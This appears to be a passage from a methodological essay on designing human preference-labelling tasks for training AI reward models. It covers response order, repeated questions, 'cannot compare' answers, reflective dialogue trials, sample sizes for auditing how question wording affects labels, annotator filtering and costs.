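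Developers can balance the order of responses with almost no extra work, but they also need to record it. Order may have little effect on which response annotators choose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no significant tendency to choose the first or second response. Developers can vary the wording of the instructions in the same way. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had AI models compare jokes in random order under four versions of the instructions (two wordings, each with and without a request to play a professional comedian). A developer who did this with annotators could see whether the preferred joke depended on the wording. But averaging over the four versions gives each one equal weight, which the developer would need to justify, unlike averaging over response order.

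A few repeated questions are enough to estimate how often people change their answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used 75 of its 1,047 judgments for this purpose, and people favoured the same response on 68.0% of them. People can change their minds for good reasons if the repeat comes much later, but they may remember their first answer if it comes too soon. Jenke and King consider the risk of remembering small in their surveys, because none of the 9,472 people in an earlier study that used the same method mentioned seeing a repeated question. Annotators are probably more likely to remember a short story than a list of a candidate's attributes.

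Asking annotators for both a choice and separate ratings on some pairs shows where the two conflict, but not which to trust, and the annotators may not know either. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared writing a prompt with making choices as ways for people to tell an AI what they want. Two choices were enough to match the predictive value of a prompt, but participants often picked the less accurate method.

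"Equal" and "cannot compare" should be separate answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered AI models the answers "Equal" and "Depends" in moral dilemmas, left both out of the rankings and reported how often the models gave them. But its instructions used "Depends" for both "it depends" and "cannot decide". A follow-up question, such as "What would you need to know?", could separate annotators who lack information from those who would still be unable to decide if they had it.

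Annotators' reasons can show how they understand a word such as "helpful", although people sometimes give reasons for choices they didn't make. It seems safer to ask for reasons after the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) asked three AI models about affordable housing. Gemma 3 12B's choices matched its direct answers 98.6% of the time when it gave its reasons afterwards, but only 64.7% when it gave them first. The other two models also changed more answers when the reasons came first. People may react differently, and an answer that follows an explanation may be more considered, but asking for reasons first still changes how the question is framed.

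Annotators also need enough time. When Jenke and King assigned time limits at random, haste was still linked to instability, which fell to 26% at six seconds per question. Comparing two long AI responses takes longer than that. Time spent isn't always a sign of care, though. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, annotators who agreed with each other had reread the responses more often, while those who disagreed had switched between them more often. Hard pairs may cause both the switching and the disagreement, so making people reread might not help.

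Discussion lets annotators notice what they missed. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports independently, then discussed any disagreements. The researchers discarded cases that remained unresolved, reasoning that each report might have its own advantages. Those may be the pairs that people can't rank, so keeping them under a separate label, along with the rankings from before the discussion, would be more informative.

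### A trial of reflective dialogue

The most direct test of reflection for AI training is in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025). In its first study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent that picks apples in a grid of orchards, some of which belong to other agents. An AI model showed each person several examples and asked for their thoughts. It then guessed which features mattered to them, suggested others and asked for a response. Finally, it asked about a case it found hard to classify. A second AI model used the whole conversation to judge new cases.

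This model's judgments matched the person's own labels 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version that received feedback on examples but had no reflective dialogue. Both figures give respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Accuracy was 65% with reflective dialogue and 53% without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

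The dialogue took about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. Participants also labelled 50 cases, at a rate of about eight minutes per 30 labels in the first study and seven in the second. A small neural network trained on 30 of one person's labels was right 59% of the time about respect and 79% of the time about the car. The dialogue did better than ordinary labels in the first study, but labels were quicker and more accurate in the second. Reflection seems most useful when people understand a word differently and the developer can collect only a few examples from each person.

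Some interactive methods don't allow for preferences that form during questioning. Despite its title, *Preference Construction* (2025) assumes that a person's answers reflect a fixed set of scores, and it chooses each new comparison to learn more about those scores. The method has no way to represent someone changing their mind halfway through.

### Auditing two ways of asking

Suppose a developer wants to know whether annotators favour longer responses more when the question is "Which response is better?" than when it is "Which would you rather receive?" The developer assigns the two wordings at random and counts how often annotators choose the longer response. If p₁ and p₂ are the true shares under each wording, the number of labels needed for each is

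n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For shares of 55% and 45%, this works out as

n = 7.85 × 0.495 / 0.01 ≈ 389

so the audit needs about 390 labels per frame. A 5-point shift would take about 1,570.

A 10-point shift is worth detecting because it can reverse what the trained model does. The reward gap is 0.20 in favour of the longer response under the first wording and 0.20 against it under the second. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 7.4 under the first wording and divides them by the same factor under the second.

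If 215 of 390 labels favour the longer response under one wording and 176 of 390 under the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points. This is good evidence that the wording affects the labels, but a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

The developer has to decide in advance which feature to count. If a new wording moves half of the pairs 10 points towards A and the other half 10 points towards B, counting votes for A will show no effect. Broukhim and colleagues found a pattern like this when they compared reading with listening.

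Labels from the same annotator also tend to resemble one another. Suppose each annotator gives ten labels under a single wording, and any two of them correlate at 0.1. The audit then needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many labels, or about 740 per wording. Giving each annotator both wordings avoids most of this increase.

Asking the same annotators about the same pairs under both wordings takes fewer labels. If 17.5% of answers change in one direction and 7.5% in the other, about 194 pairs of answers are enough, or 388 labels instead of 778. The imbalance between the two directions shows the frame effect, since many answers would change even if the wording stayed the same. However, annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

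### From audit to training data

Together with repeats and a "cannot compare" button, the audit can guide what the developer does with the labels:

| What the developer finds | What to do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stable over time and across frames | Train on it | Whether an untested frame would change it |
| Unstable over time only | Average the repeated answers | Whether annotators were torn or inattentive |
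| Stable within each frame but different between frames | Justify one frame or treat the pair as unranked | Which frame suits the model's users, if either does |
| Annotators answer "cannot compare" | Keep it as its own label | Whether more information would give them a preference |

These rules are practical for kinds of pairs, such as feedback on personal writing. They are impractical for individual pairs, because a developer would need about 390 labels per frame for each pair to classify it with the same confidence.

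Averaging repeated answers should preserve how often annotators chose each response. Suppose an annotator picks A over B 70% of the time. If the developer asks three times and records only the majority answer, A will win 78% of the time, and the reward gap between A and B will grow from 0.85 to 1.29. With enough repeats, A would nearly always win, and a moderate preference would look like certainty. Training on all three answers avoids this.

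Averaging does not remove a frame effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a less visible version of this problem, in which annotators who spend weeks reading distressing material may all begin to favour more comforting responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but have no data yet, so it is unknown whether this happens. Their argument is still a good reason to record when each annotator worked and what they had just read.

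### Who remains after filtering

Developers often remove inconsistent annotators. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 40 always choose A, 20 always choose B, and 40 see the merits of both, find the choice difficult and pick at random. A gets 60% of the labels, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The random labels pull the odds toward even, so removing those 40 annotators raises the odds to 2 to 1. At β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of A by 1,024 instead of about 58.

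If those 40 annotators hadn't read the responses, the developer would be right to remove them. Easy pairs can help the developer check whether they did. Someone who reliably rejects a response that ignores the question, but wavers between A and B, is probably paying attention. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead estimates attentiveness from how often a user prefers the more powerful of two models, since a casual user might pick each equally often. But an attentive user who likes the weaker model's gentler tone might do the same.

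Attention checks, which ask people to follow an odd instruction or answer an obvious question, are an unreliable filter. Pass rates ranged from about 30% to nearly 100% across the six checks that Jenke and King tried. They recommend instead asking people how preoccupied they were before they started, because the answer predicts instability and only 6.2% of people changed it during the survey. However, about a third of people described themselves as fairly or very preoccupied, so excluding them would make the dataset represent a narrower population.

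Filtering annotators by consistency could also make the sample older, since the oldest group in Jenke and King's surveys changed their answers 11 percentage points less often than the youngest. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so whether filtering skews the sample may depend on the task. Developers can check by comparing the annotators they keep with those they remove.

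### When training or reflection creates the answer

Agreement between annotators is weak evidence of a shared preference if the developer has taught them what to say. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow a rule and succeeded, at least in the game the participants had practised. If one group of annotators learns to put frankness first and another learns to put kindness first, members of each group might agree with one another on 90% of pairs, even though the first group picks A+ and the second picks B. A developer who hired only one group would see high agreement and no sign of the conflict. This is fine if the labels are meant to apply the developer's published rule, but they aren't evidence that people independently favour it.

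Reflection raises a similar problem. Blair and colleagues report that the AI's suggestions led some participants to reconsider what "respectful" meant, and seven of the 21 revised their feedback. Participants labelled the test cases only after the dialogue, so a model that had read the dialogue would predict their labels better whether the dialogue had helped them express an old view or given them a new one. In the study of the car, only one of nine participants revised their feedback, yet accuracy rose by about as much. This suggests that part of the gain came from helping people explain views they already had, but nine people are too few to be sure.

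Other research gives reason for caution. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that AI-written arguments can change how plausible people find an answer. Wu cites experiments in which people were misled about which face they had chosen and then carried the false preference into later choices. Wu recommends that annotators state their criteria before committing to an answer, but hasn't tested this.

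A randomised trial could help show whether the dialogue uncovers people's existing preferences or persuades them of new ones. Half of the participants would hear suggestions about property rights, and the other half about cleaning up rubbish. If both groups reached similar definitions of respect and still held them a week later, that would be evidence of discovery. If each group adopted the ideas it had heard, the preference would have come from the dialogue. Such a preference isn't necessarily worse than a hasty first answer, since someone may be grateful for a consideration they had overlooked. But the developer would have to defend the choice of suggestions, and could no longer present the result as what people thought all along.

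### What the measures cost and whether they improve models

Some of these measures are cheap. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour for a task of about half an hour, or roughly 74 cents per usable judgment, before platform fees and the cost of discarded work. At that rate, the labels for the basic audit would cost about $580. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per label, they would cost about $800 to $8,000. Repeating 75 judgments increased the total by about 8%. A 16-minute dialogue at the same hourly wage would cost about $3.70, the same as five ordinary judgments. Expert annotators would cost more, and auditing ten kinds of pairs would take ten times as many labels.

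The benefits are much less certain. Blair and colleagues improved predictions of individual judgments, but only in two simple settings and with an old model, GPT-3.5. They didn't use the predictions to train an agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got better reward functions only in grid games, and the tie labels that helped language models came from automatic scores or AI judges, not from people.

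None of these studies compared a language model trained on labels from a redesigned human task with one trained on ordinary labels at the same cost. Bansal and colleagues suggest that evaluating models with a question format may favour those trained on labels collected in that format, so evaluators in such a comparison should both choose between the two models' responses and rate them separately.
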